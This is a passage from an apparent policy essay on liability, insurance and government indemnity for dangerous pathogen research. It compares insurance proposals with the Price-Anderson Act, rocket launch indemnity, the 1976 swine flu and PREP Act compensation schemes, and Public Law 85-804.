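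Inspectors can check equipment more easily than behaviour. They can see a containment system, but not whether a technician skipped a filter check. Insurers would also need to know which precautions matter. After meetings with industry and scientists, NTI (2018) warned that without a widely agreed safety standard for biological research, insurers would probably not set requirements for laboratories to qualify for cover. It wanted experts to agree on technical standards that insurers could verify in countries with different legal systems.

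The usual answer to moral hazard is an excess, the first part of any claim, which the insured party pays itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest one for research institutions. An excess works well for ordinary accidents but badly when the laboratory is judgment-proof. Even if ours had to pay the first $1 billion, which is everything it owns, halving the risk through precautions the insurer couldn't see would save it only $50,000 a year. The insurer would have to inspect the laboratory to protect the public from the largest accidents.

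Two of the practical compromises that Farquhar and colleagues suggest would make premiums depend less on how careful a laboratory is. They worry that laboratories will hide accidents and near misses if reporting them raises the premium, so they suggest forbidding such increases. But insurers would then have to ignore some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. To limit paperwork, they also suggest setting one price for a whole category of similar experiments. A laboratory that installed the second system would then pay the same as one that didn't, unless the categories were based partly on containment.

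### Two ways to charge for dangerous experiments

In *Effective policy?*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed that the law require insurance for any laboratory doing potentially catastrophic dual-use research, meaning work whose results could do great good or great harm. He had in mind damage of roughly $100 million to $1 trillion, and would have started with research on potential pandemic pathogens. An insurer might insist on the highest level of containment, or on altering a virus so that it can't spread easily among humans.

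His example was foot-and-mouth disease. The 2007 escape from Pirbright was costly, but an outbreak in 2001 had done £8 billion of damage, and he thought the laboratory might have been more careful if it had expected to pay part of a bill that size. He also pointed out that many safety rules exist to protect laboratory workers, while a pandemic would mostly harm people outside the laboratory.

Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie developed the proposal in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (2016) and published a revised version in 2017. They describe two ways to price risk and add that price to the cost of a grant.

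The first is strict liability with compulsory insurance. A legislature would impose the liability and specify which losses count, perhaps including illness but excluding lost tourism. Insurers would set the price. Many universities now insure themselves, setting aside money for claims instead of buying a policy. That works for a burnt hand or a small outbreak, but the 2016 paper suggests that their financial planners may never consider what a catastrophic experiment could cost.

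Under the second approach, a public body would commission a risk assessment and convert expected deaths into money, using the value that governments place on preventing a death. The laboratory would pay that amount before starting work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest giving the money to the agencies that would have to deal with a disaster. Nobody would need to persuade an insurer to take part or prove afterwards which laboratory released the virus. But an insurer that sets the price too low can lose its own money, whereas an official assessor faces mainly political pressure, and would face a lot of it from both scientists and their opponents.

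Either approach would raise the cost of research. The three researchers want governments to increase life science budgets to match, since taxpayers already bear the risk, although its price is hidden from them. The extra money should go into the general pool that all projects compete for. If funders refunded each laboratory's premium instead, our director would once again save nothing by buying the second system.

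### One year of research at four prices

Farquhar and colleagues say that the risk of a pandemic can be estimated but that estimates lead to disagreement, and they cite both sides of a dispute over influenza. They don't settle on a probability or propose a price for any experiment. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who later signed the briefs in the New York cases, and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from work on a dangerous, easily transmissible strain. They multiplied the rate at which staff in American high-containment laboratories had caught infections at work, about 0.2 percent per laboratory each year, by a 5 to 60 percent chance that one such infection would spread widely. This gave a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 that one laboratory would start a pandemic in a year.

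Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory in the Netherlands had made a strain of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, replied in 2015 that average accident rates did not describe a purpose-built laboratory with extra safeguards. His own estimate was lower by many orders of magnitude.

If a pandemic costs $16 trillion, the estimated cost of COVID-19, the fair charge for one laboratory would be as follows. The two lower probabilities are hypothetical.

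| Chance of starting a pandemic in a year | Fair charge for the year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $16 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $1.6 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | $1,600 |

The first two prices would end the research, and the last would not affect it. Our imaginary laboratory's chance of an accident is at the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but its $100 billion accident is small compared with COVID-19.

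The US government's own study, done by Gryphon Scientific, did not settle the dispute. The firm published a calculation of the absolute risk but, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, did not fully support it. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, both members of the firm, called for basic research on how laboratory accidents happen. Specialists still do not agree on a figure for the risk. A price can at least show funders what they are assuming. A funder that charged a laboratory $1.6 million a year would in effect be accepting that the chance of a pandemic was about 1 in 10 million, and critics could ask for the evidence.

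### Whether anyone would sell the cover

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have none for engineered pandemics. Cotton-Barratt, like Farquhar and colleagues, responds by pointing to terrorism insurance. Insurers also have models of natural pandemics, so what they lack is an estimate of the chance of an escape, and governments could pay for research on that. But governments subsidise terrorism insurance, according to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, which weakens the comparison.

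Competition may not produce accurate prices either. An insurer that charges a tenth of the fair premium for a 1 in 10,000 risk will probably make a profit every year for decades. Farquhar and colleagues hope that fear of the "winner's curse" will prevent such underpricing. Experienced insurers know that the bidder with the most optimistic estimate of the risk tends to win the business, so they raise their prices. Cotton-Barratt thinks insurers are more likely to charge too much than too little.

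Insurers could also refuse to cover the research. Pielke would treat a refusal as a strong signal that the research is too dangerous to do. It might be, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that insurers could also refuse because the market would be tiny and modeling the risk could cost more than the business would earn. A government that banned whatever insurers declined to cover might therefore ban quite safe research because too few laboratories wanted to do it.

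The amount of money available is a firmer limit, because an insurer, like a laboratory, cannot pay more than it has. Two leaders of the reinsurance industry, which insures insurers, told Pielke that they could cover gain-of-function research, but not losses large enough to threaten their own survival. The industry's capital in 2022 was $638 billion, about 4 percent of the $16 trillion estimate of COVID-19's cost. A pandemic would also bring claims on life insurance and other policies, so much of that capital would be needed elsewhere.

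Farquhar and colleagues would therefore cap liability at a fixed sum for the whole industry, and they accept that regulators would have to deal with the most extreme risks. They also mention catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a specified disaster happens, so that it is available to victims. Even so, $60 billion of cover for our laboratory would take up more than 9 percent of the world's reinsurance capital. The same capital could, however, back several laboratories that were unlikely to have accidents in the same year.

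Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a cleverer way to charge for losses above the limit. A firm would first prove that it had enough assets and insurance for most accidents, and then pay a tax equal to the expected loss beyond that amount. To set the tax, the government would invite insurers or rival firms to bid for a small share of the excess, such as 5 percent, so that the price came from a bidder with money at stake who didn't have to cover the whole loss. Suppose our laboratory has the second system and can show $10 billion of assets and insurance. An accident would leave another $90 billion of losses, with an expected cost of $4.5 million a year. A bidder would cover 5 percent of those losses, up to $4.5 billion, for about $225,000 a year, and the government would charge the laboratory at the same rate for the other 95 percent.

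The tax would restore the laboratory's incentive to buy the second system, but an early accident could cost far more than the fund had collected, and the public would have to cover the gap. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, who designed the scheme with oil drilling in mind, suggest using the worst accident so far as a guide to how much money a firm must show it has. For drilling, that was the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for which BP set up a $20 billion fund. For virology, it could be a modest outbreak or the COVID-19 pandemic, depending on how the pandemic began.

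### Theft and misuse

Insurance against accidents does not cover the deliberate release of a virus, yet Farquhar and colleagues report that Gryphon Scientific judged the risks from deliberate misuse to be at least as large as those from accidents. Cotton-Barratt would make a laboratory liable for any release of a virus it had made, whether accidental or deliberate. The laboratory could then not avoid liability by arguing that it did not control the person who stole the virus, and its insurer would have a reason to ask about locks and background checks.

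It would not cover an attack by a terrorist who built the virus from a published paper. He may have used work by several research groups, and a court would struggle to say which of them caused the attack. The 2016 version of the proposal mentions market-share liability, under which everyone who might have contributed pays a proportion. But researchers might then have to pay for crimes unrelated to their own work, and careful groups would pay alongside careless ones.

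A central charge avoids the problem because the laboratory pays before anyone knows whether an attack will happen. But the assessors would have to guess how many people want to start a pandemic and how much a particular paper would help them. That is harder than estimating how often filters fail, and it would leave the assessors more open to political pressure. Still, if the risk of misuse is as large as the risk of accidents, leaving it out would make the charge at least 50 percent too low.

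### Research that moves abroad

A country that charges for dangerous research may drive it abroad. Farquhar and colleagues expect few scientists to leave the best laboratories to avoid a premium. Pielke is less confident that other governments would cooperate. Some might ignore the requirement, and military or secret research would escape it.

Even a few laboratories moving abroad could undo the benefit, because a pandemic that starts abroad is just as dangerous. Suppose ten laboratories, each contributing one unit of risk, face the new charge. Eight stay and halve their risk, while two move to a country where accidents are five times as likely. The total risk rises from 10 units to 14. If only one laboratory moved and the other nine halved their risk, the total would fall slightly, to 9.5.

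Farquhar and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that leading journals require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers, wherever the authors work. A scientist who moved abroad to save money would then lose the publications her career depends on. But their article also cites a 2012 survey of 127 life science journals in which none reported ever refusing a paper on security grounds, which is a reason to doubt the proposal. Editors could check an insurance certificate more easily than they could judge whether a paper was dangerous, but the requirement would not affect companies and armies that never meant to publish.

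## How government indemnity works for nuclear power, space launch and vaccines

In the 1950s American power companies had the same problem as our laboratory. An accident at one of their planned reactors could cause far more damage than they could pay for, and private insurers would cover only the first $60 million. Congress responded by promising indemnity in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and has since made comparable promises to rocket companies, vaccine makers and defence contractors. All these schemes protect companies from ruin, but injured people fare much better under some than under others.

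### Who pays after a reactor accident

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), compensation for an accident at a large reactor comes in layers. The first layer is the largest liability policy on the market, currently $500 million, which the operator of each site must buy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025.

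If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in an industry pool share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They pay nothing towards this second layer until there is an accident, and then owe up to about $158 million per reactor. They can be charged a further 5 percent if that seems too little to cover the damage.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
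|---|---|---|
| Site policy | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $750 million |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress, if it chooses | No fixed sum |

Collecting the pool's full amount would take more than six years, because owners cannot be required to pay more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor. A federal court would also have to approve a plan for which claims come first before victims could receive more than 15 percent of the funds.

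The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. The Act commits Congress to consider paying more, but it doesn't say where the money would come from, so victims of a very large accident have no guarantee of compensation beyond that limit. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident, with releases from three reactors on one site, would draw on the pool three times and raise the limit to $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

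The public layer was once a true indemnity. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that insurers would provide. In return, it charged reactor owners $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity, or $90,000 a year for a reactor with a capacity of 3 million kilowatts. That was a fair price only if the yearly chance of a full payout was about 1 in 5,600. The fee depended on the reactor's size, not on how safely it was run. The industry pool gradually took over the government's share, and had replaced it for large reactors by 1982.

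### One defendant and few defences

Price-Anderson channels the cost of an accident to the operator. If a faulty valve caused a meltdown, the victims could sue the company that made it, but the operator's policy and the industry pool cover anyone legally liable, so the valve maker would pay nothing. Homeowners can't claim on their own insurance, because every American property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents.

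After a severe release of radiation, which the Act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator must waive most of its legal defences. It can't argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was partly to blame. This is in effect strict liability, although the victim must still prove that the radiation caused her illness. After a smaller release, ordinary tort law applies.

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It was the worst American nuclear power accident so far, but the commission decided that the release was not severe enough to trigger the waiver. The insurers, who had $140 million of cover available, still paid some people very quickly. By the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, adjusters were ready to advance them living expenses. The insurers asked families to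 return any money they didn't spend, and received several thousand dollars back. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

People who blamed the accident for their illnesses did much worse. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against about 2,000 of them because they had too little evidence that they had received a large enough dose of radiation, and the last of the litigation ended in 2003. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts total claims and legal costs at about $71 million. A Congressional Research Service briefing (2018) gave the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' figure of $151 million, but the 2025 edition uses the commission's number. Dozens of other incidents have led to smaller payments. No incident has used up a site's own insurance, so the industry pool has never paid anyone, and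 nobody knows how well it would work.

### Small reactors, universities and federal laboratories

The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors with an electrical capacity below 100 megawatts. Their owners don't belong to the industry pool. They buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's power and the local population, and the government pays any further damages up to a total of $560 million.

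This leads to odd differences between plants with the same total output. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. One $74 million policy would cover all six, and the government would provide up to $486 million more. The operator of a single reactor with the same total output would need a $500 million policy and could owe the industry pool $165.9 million after another operator's accident.

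Non-profit colleges that run reactors for teaching and research get the best terms. They don't have to buy any insurance. A college bears the first $250,000 of its liability, and the government covers the rest, up to $500 million. This is direct government indemnity for scientific research, though the reactors are small enough that a $500 million accident is hard to imagine.

The companies and universities that run nuclear facilities for the Department of Energy, including some of its research laboratories, also have a full indemnity. Their liability for one accident is capped at $16.6 billion, and the department pays all of it. In exchange, they accept penalties that an ordinary tort defendant wouldn't face. The department can fine them for breaking safety rules even if nobody is hurt, and employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal charges. Fines for a non-profit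 contractor can't exceed its management fee under the contract, so a university that earns a small fee risks only a small fine. The indemnity covers only nuclear accidents, so it wouldn't apply if a virus escaped from one of these laboratories.

Congress has extended the government's power to cover new reactors five times. The latest extension, in 2024, added 40 years and runs to the end of 2065. Once covered, a reactor stays covered for as long as it operates, so one that opens in 2060 could well have coverage into the next century.

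### Rockets and the one-in-ten-million line

Congress created a separate indemnity scheme for commercial rockets in 1988 to help a young industry grow, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*. Another reason for the government to get involved was a 1972 treaty, which requires it to compensate other countries for damage on the ground from rockets launched from the United States, regardless of who owns them or how careful the owner was.

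Before each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates the maximum probable loss, which is the most damage to outsiders that it considers realistically possible. Under its rules, the chance of a larger loss should be less than 1 in 10 million. The company must insure itself for the maximum probable loss or $500 million, whichever is less. According to SpaceNews, the government would then pay claims above the insured amount, up to a much higher limit.

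The government has not committed the money to cover space launch accidents. PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, a guide to the statute, explains that the President must send Congress a compensation plan within 90 days of a court finding that the damage may exceed the required insurance. Congress must then approve the plan and provide the funds. Each plan is limited to $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, which is roughly $4 billion today.

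| Damage | Insurer pays | Government pays, if Congress agrees | Company still owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $900 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | About $4 billion | About $5.9 billion |

As the last row shows, a launch company becomes liable again for damages above the government's share, whereas Price-Anderson caps what the nuclear industry owes. Victims of a very large launch accident can therefore seek the rest from the company, up to the value of its assets.

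If the FAA's estimates are right, taxpayers face a 1 in 10 million chance of paying $4 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of $400 per launch. If the true chance is a thousand times higher, the expected cost is $400,000. NASA's estimates for Cassini are a reason to treat very small official probabilities with some suspicion.

The rocket company, its contractors, its customers and the government must also sign a mutual waiver for each launch, agreeing to bear their own losses and not to sue one another. If the rocket destroys a university's satellite, the university can't sue the company that built the engine. This avoids much litigation among parties who chose to take part. People on the ground have signed nothing, so they can sue anyone involved, but they have to prove their case under ordinary tort law. The government won't pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct.

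No launch accident is known to have led to a government payment. Congress has repeatedly renewed the scheme for a few years at a time, most recently to 30 September 2028. To qualify, a company must submit a complete licence application by that date. The scheme excludes flights under experimental permits, which the FAA can issue to companies testing new designs of reusable suborbital rockets. The most experimental commercial flights can therefore have less protection than routine ones.

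### Suing the Treasury over a flu vaccine

In January 1976 the US Centers for Disease Control proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines. It reasoned that vaccination protects the community as well as the patient, so the community owes something to anyone vaccination harms. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* reports that a member of the Surgeon General's staff returned the proposal with a handwritten note saying "This is not a problem." Weeks later, swine flu broke out in New Jersey, and the government decided in response to try to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's makers, who refused to release it unless the government protected them from lawsuits.

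In the *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976), Congress then made the United States the defendant in place of the vaccine makers, which is not quite the same as indemnifying them. Anyone injured by the vaccine had to sue the government instead of the maker, the clinic or the nurse. They could still use every argument they would have had against a private company, including strict liability. Congress also made the discretionary function exception, which had defeated the victims at Texas City, inapplicable to these claims. People injured by the vaccine were therefore in a much stronger position than our shopkeeper would be if she sued a federal laboratory today.

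In return, Congress set demanding conditions for vaccine makers and clinics. Makers could earn no profit on the swine flu vaccine and had to pass any refund of their insurance premiums on to the government. Clinics had to give the injections free of charge and explain the risks on a consent form. Anyone who failed to cooperate in defending a lawsuit could lose the protection. Most importantly, if a participant's negligence or breach of contract had caused an injury, the Justice Department could sue to recover the government's costs, so a careless company could still end up paying even though the patient could not sue it.

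Swine flu vaccination began on 1 October 1976. Officials stopped it in mid-December because they had found that vaccinated people were more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. About 45 million people had been vaccinated by then, and the expected epidemic never occurred.

Claimants with Guillain-Barré had to prove only that the vaccine had caused their illness, because the government had agreed not to contest liability. This was easy for someone who fell ill within a few weeks, but much harder for a man whose symptoms began after 116 days. *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program*, by Congress's auditors at GAO, counted more than 3,000 claims by December 1978, seeking a total of about $3.16 billion. The government had paid only 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. Payments grew as cases settled or reached judgment, and the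 usual figure for the final total is around $90 million. That is about $2 for each person vaccinated, or less than 3 percent of what claimants had sought by 1978.

### The PREP Act is mainly immunity

For public health emergencies, Congress took the opposite approach in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, the makers, distributors and providers of the listed vaccines, drugs and tests are immune from lawsuits over harm these products cause. The government does not take their place as defendant. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists a single exception, for death or serious physical injury resulting from "willful misconduct", a standard that negligence does not meet, however severe.

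The injured can instead apply to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, within one year. They don't have to prove fault, but they must show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury. Falling ill soon after an injection is not sufficient. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, officials decide claims without a hearing and the fund doesn't pay claimants' legal costs. Claimants who disagree with a decision can ask for an internal review but can't appeal to a court.

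The fund had paid very few people as of 1 June 2026, according to *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that runs the fund.

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed since 2010 | 14,760 |
| Awaiting a decision | 6,756 |
| Denied | 7,855 |
| Found eligible | 149 |
| Paid | 90 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the decisions went in the claimant's favour, and the rate has been falling. GAO's *COVID-19* reported 92 eligible claims out of 3,483 decisions by June 2024. In the next two years, the fund made about 4,500 more decisions and found 57 more people eligible.

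These figures don't show how often the products caused harm. Only 1,682 claims were denied because the claimant had not proved a qualifying injury. Another 2,673 claimants had missed the deadline, and 3,081 had not sent in the required medical records. Some of these people may have had valid claims, and others may have been ill for reasons unrelated to a vaccine. The fund can't tell which because it never examined their records.

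Most payments are small, because the fund covers only medical bills and lost earnings that nobody else has paid, plus death benefits for survivors. In spring 2026, KFF counted 81 payments totalling more than $13 million, 60 of them for less than $10,000. A single payment of $5.9 million, to someone with a rare clotting disorder after a COVID-19 vaccine, made up a large part of the total. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to a person with Guillain-Barré syndrome.

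In 1986 Congress set up a different federal fund for routine vaccines, such as those for measles and polio, financed by a tax on each dose. Officials presume that a vaccine caused certain injuries if they appear within a set time. In other cases, the claimant has to show only that the vaccine was more likely than not to blame. The fund usually pays the claimant's lawyer, and a claimant who loses can go to court. It has made more than 12,000 payments worth $4.89 billion and found 48 percent of decided claims eligible. The two funds deal with different vaccines and injuries, so part of the gap in their results may have medical causes, but KFF attributes most of it to how the programmes work.

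The health department may move the emergency fund a little closer to that model. According to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*, the department planned to propose in November 2026 a table of injuries that officials would presume COVID-19 products had caused. This would help people with a listed condition, which might include heart inflammation, but it would not restore anyone's right to sue. The immunity for COVID-19 products runs to the end of 2029.

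In 1976 injured people could sue the government, which could then recover the money from a negligent company. The PREP Act allows neither, and the company pays nothing even if it was negligent. The government requires much less of companies in return than it did in 1976. For example, it does not ban profits or make companies contribute to the fund, which depends on what Congress provides each year. Companies must still satisfy the regulators who authorise the product, but they would have to do that without the Act too.

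### Promises in government contracts

The fourth scheme is the least known and the one that could most easily cover dangerous research. Officials normally can't promise to pay an unlimited sum, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. Public Law 85-804, from 1958, lets the President exempt certain agencies from such restrictions when this would help national defence. Under an executive order that President Nixon amended in 1971, those agencies can promise to cover contractors against "unusually hazardous" or nuclear risks.

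The contract must define the risk, and approval has to come from the top of the agency. The contractor says how much insurance it has, and the agency decides whether that is enough. If an accident happens, the insurance pays first and the government pays the rest, with no ceiling. The contractor must report claims promptly and let the government take over its defence if the government chooses. The contractor loses the cover if its senior managers were guilty of wilful misconduct or bad faith, but not if they were only careless.

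Suppose the Army hires our laboratory to test whether a new vaccine protects animals against an altered virus. The contract lists an escape of the virus as an unusually hazardous risk and requires $500 million of insurance. The virus escapes and does $100 billion of damage. If the victims can all prove negligence, the insurer pays $500 million and the Treasury pays $99.5 billion. The laboratory keeps its $1 billion of buildings and investments, and the victims receive full compensation, which they would not get under any other scheme described here.

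The victims have to win their lawsuit first, and the defence for contractors that follow government specifications could defeat it. If it did, the laboratory would owe nothing and the Treasury would have nothing to pay.

Agencies have used the law for production as well as research. In 1998 the Army gave this protection to the maker of its anthrax vaccine because some soldiers might react badly to it. Another statute from the 1950s lets the military departments make a similar promise in contracts for research and development. But the promise has to be in the contract. Two companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange for the Army sought reimbursement from the government for settling veterans' claims. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them because their contracts contained no such term and the Court would not infer one.

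The cost of Public Law 85-804 is hard to determine because the government's indemnity promises are scattered across individual contracts, and there seems to be no public total of the payments.

### Which schemes protect research

The table compares the four schemes, with the two vaccine laws in separate rows because they work so differently.

| Scheme | Who pays | What the injured must prove | What the state requires | Paid so far |
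|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (large reactors) | Insurer, then the industry, up to $16.3 billion; then Congress if it chooses | Causation and loss after a severe release; otherwise an ordinary tort claim | A licence, $500 million of insurance, a share in the pool, waived defences | About $71 million for Three Mile Island, and smaller sums elsewhere |
| Launch indemnity | Insurer up to $500 million at most; then Congress if it agrees, up to roughly $4 billion; then the company | An ordinary tort claim | A licence, insurance, mutual waivers | No known government payment |
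| Swine flu programme, 1976 | The government, which could recover from negligent participants | Any claim valid against a private company; causation alone for Guillain-Barré | No profit, free injections, consent forms, cooperation | Around $90 million |
| PREP Act | A federal fund; the company pays nothing without wilful misconduct | Direct causation of a serious injury, but not fault | Little beyond ordinary regulation | More than $13 million |
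| Public Law 85-804 | Insurer, then the government without limit | An ordinary tort claim | A defined risk, top-level approval, adequate insurance | No public total |

Price-Anderson was written for power stations, but it also protects university reactors and the Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories, on easier terms than commercial operators get. Launch indemnity is for commercial rocket launches. It can cover a scientific satellite carried on a licensed launch, but not a test flight under an experimental permit. The 1976 programme was for making and giving a vaccine, although Congress let it pay for some research on the vaccine's effects.

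The fund for routine vaccines excludes people injured in trials, but the PREP Act can apply to vaccines still in development, as *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* points out. If a virus escaped from a vaccine developer's laboratory and infected the shopkeeper, the developer might claim immunity under the Act, because the Federal Register (2024) describes the protection as covering losses from a product's manufacture as well as its use. But the statute itself ties the immunity to someone having received or used the product. The shopkeeper had done neither, so she could probably sue.

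Our laboratory, a private institution that studies viruses on an NIH grant, would get very little from these indemnity schemes. It doesn't run a reactor or launch rockets, and its grant for basic research is not a defence contract and does not fund the development of a listed medicine. After an accident there, the shopkeeper would have to win in court and then collect from a laboratory worth $1 billion, or hope that Congress passed a special law, as it did for the victims of Texas City.

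## Whether indemnity makes researchers careless or keeps useful research alive

The government could make our laboratory a promise like those it makes to reactor owners and rocket companies. It might offer to pay all damages above $500 million, leaving the laboratory to pay or insure the rest.

1. Research brings large benefits to people who neither pay for it nor carry it out.
2. The threat of liability for a rare disaster stops some of this research.
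3. Private insurers will not cover such disasters.
4. If one happens, the state will end up paying much of the cost anyway.
5. The state should therefore promise in advance to pay, and charge a fee or impose conditions in return.

Somebody could accept the first four claims and still reject the last, because a promise to pay might make laboratories careless.

### Helping research by covering its risks

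Much research benefits outsiders, but that alone doesn't explain why the state should support it with an indemnity instead of money. In Regulation's *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson* (2002), the economist Anthony Heyes accepts that Vice President Dick Cheney may have been right to warn that nobody would invest in nuclear plants without the Price-Anderson Act. He says this is no reason to renew the Act, because many activities would stop without a subsidy and some of them should. He would accept a liability cap only if it offset some other market failure. Basic research has a better claim to a cap on those terms than a mature electricity industry, since a laboratory can't charge the patients who eventually benefit. Even so, Heyes thinks a government that wants to favour an industry should give it "a big pot of cash" and leave its incentive to be safe intact.

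Free indemnity also gives the largest subsidy to the most dangerous research. Covering our laboratory above $500 million would cost the state an expected $9.95 million a year. A laboratory doing equally useful research at a tenth of the risk would get cover worth $995,000 a year.

At most $50,000 of the $9.95 million would benefit our laboratory. It owns $1 billion, so it expects to lose at most $100,000 a year without indemnity and $50,000 with it. The other $9.9 million goes to victims who would otherwise have collected nothing, which is a good reason to offer the cover but does little to keep research going. Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, makes a similar point about reactors. Without the cap, a utility could still escape the largest claims through bankruptcy, so comparing the cap with unlimited liability exaggerates what the industry gains from it.

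### Whether liability holds research back

A laboratory that expects to lose $100,000 a year has little financial reason to give up an experiment. On the official odds, the government's promise to indemnify rocket companies is worth at most a few hundred dollars a launch, yet the companies still want it. Brennan, Kousky and Macauley (2009), in *More than a Wing and a Prayer*, found this puzzling. Either the companies were extremely averse to risk, or they believed the danger was far greater than the government said. They might have been right about the danger, because American firms had made only 84 commercial launches between 1999 and 2009, far too few to confirm odds of 1 in 10 million. University trustees could also refuse an experiment because of a small chance of losing everything, despite its low expected loss.

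Most of the evidence on liability and innovation comes from manufacturers. Viscusi describes two studies he did with Michael J. Moore comparing firms' liability costs, as a share of sales, with their research spending and new products. Research rose with liability, levelled off, and then fell where liability costs were very high. A plausible explanation is that moderate liability gives a firm a reason to design safer products, while very heavy liability makes it cheaper to leave the market. Viscusi warns that cause and effect are hard to separate. Industries with fast technological change also had higher liability costs. He takes this as a sign that courts dislike novel products, but new products might also injure more people at first.

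Drug companies resemble our laboratory more closely, but the evidence on them is no clearer. Garber (2013), in *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation*, reviewed claims that lawsuits drive useful medicines off the market and claims that they expose hidden dangers. He found no evidence that either effect dominates, and concluded that nobody can say whether the benefits of suing drug companies exceed the costs. Almost all the plausible cases of litigation making drugs scarcer or more expensive dated from before 1990, although lawsuits with thousands of claimants continued long after.

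The question is hard to settle partly because some effects of liability are invisible. Green's *Tort Law, Deterrence and Innovation* points out that there are no systematic data on dangerous products that firms never sold because they feared a lawsuit. A company that withdraws a useful vaccine can testify to Congress about it, but nobody can identify the people whom an abandoned product would have killed.

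These studies are a poor guide to laboratories. A manufacturer can raise its prices to cover lawsuits, and it faces enough of them to know roughly what they cost. Our laboratory has no product to sell and may never face a single claim. If the New York rulings are typical, laboratories pay almost nothing for harm to outsiders, which would put them at the low end of Viscusi's curve, where more liability was associated with more research. I wouldn't predict from that how a virologist would respond to the risk of a single catastrophe. But the studies don't support the claim that modest liability would close laboratories, and the case for indemnity depends on something like that claim.

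### Insurers who refuse and a state that pays

It is easier to show that insurers are reluctant than to explain why. When Congress held hearings on rocket launches in the late 1980s, insurers had recently lost money on satellites destroyed in launch failures and in the *Challenger* accident, and the whole liability insurance industry was in a slump. Congress therefore set the launch indemnity scheme to expire after five years, but it has kept renewing the scheme long after the slump ended.

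Brennan and colleagues suggest some longer-lasting reasons. Insurers charge extra when they can't estimate a risk, and a launch company may prefer a small chance of bankruptcy to paying the higher premium. If so, insurance is available and the company has chosen to leave strangers unprotected. Compulsory insurance would deal with this better than free indemnity, at least until the damage exceeds what the insurance industry can pay. Above that level, the state has an advantage because it can tax and borrow.

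But the state may be worse than insurers at judging the risk. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* concluded that private insurers' implicit estimates of nuclear risk were more accurate than the government's. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) calculated that if administration took 60 percent of the premium, reactor premiums implied a yearly chance of a serious release of about 0.9 percent, at least thirty times the regulator's figure. They could not tell whether insurers saw more danger or just had very high costs.

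The claim that the state will pay anyway has historical support. Brennan and colleagues quote Litan's observation that governments have always helped uninsured victims of large disasters. But the help often falls well short of the damage, as it did for the farmers who couldn't move their animals in 2007. The state can also pay victims without protecting the laboratory. Under the swine flu law of 1976, for example, the government paid injured patients and could then recover the money from a careless manufacturer.

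Econlib (2016) quotes an economist who defends the Price-Anderson cap by arguing that people who expected full compensation would build too many homes and businesses near reactors. This is somewhat persuasive for a reactor in open country, but people can't avoid a pandemic by moving away. The argument also supports only paying victims less, not charging the operator less, because the state could collect the full cost from the operator and pass on only part of it to victims.

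The best reason for promising indemnity before an accident is that the state can require a laboratory that wants cover to accept an inspection or pay a fee in return. After an accident, the laboratory may have no money left. But such promises are hard to withdraw. Congress meant its 2002 backstop for terrorism insurance to be temporary, and had extended it twice by 2007.

### Free cover and priced cover

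With free cover above $500 million, our laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of having to pay $500 million, so its expected cost is $50,000 a year. The second containment system would halve that, saving $25,000 a year, but it costs $3 million, so the laboratory won't buy it.

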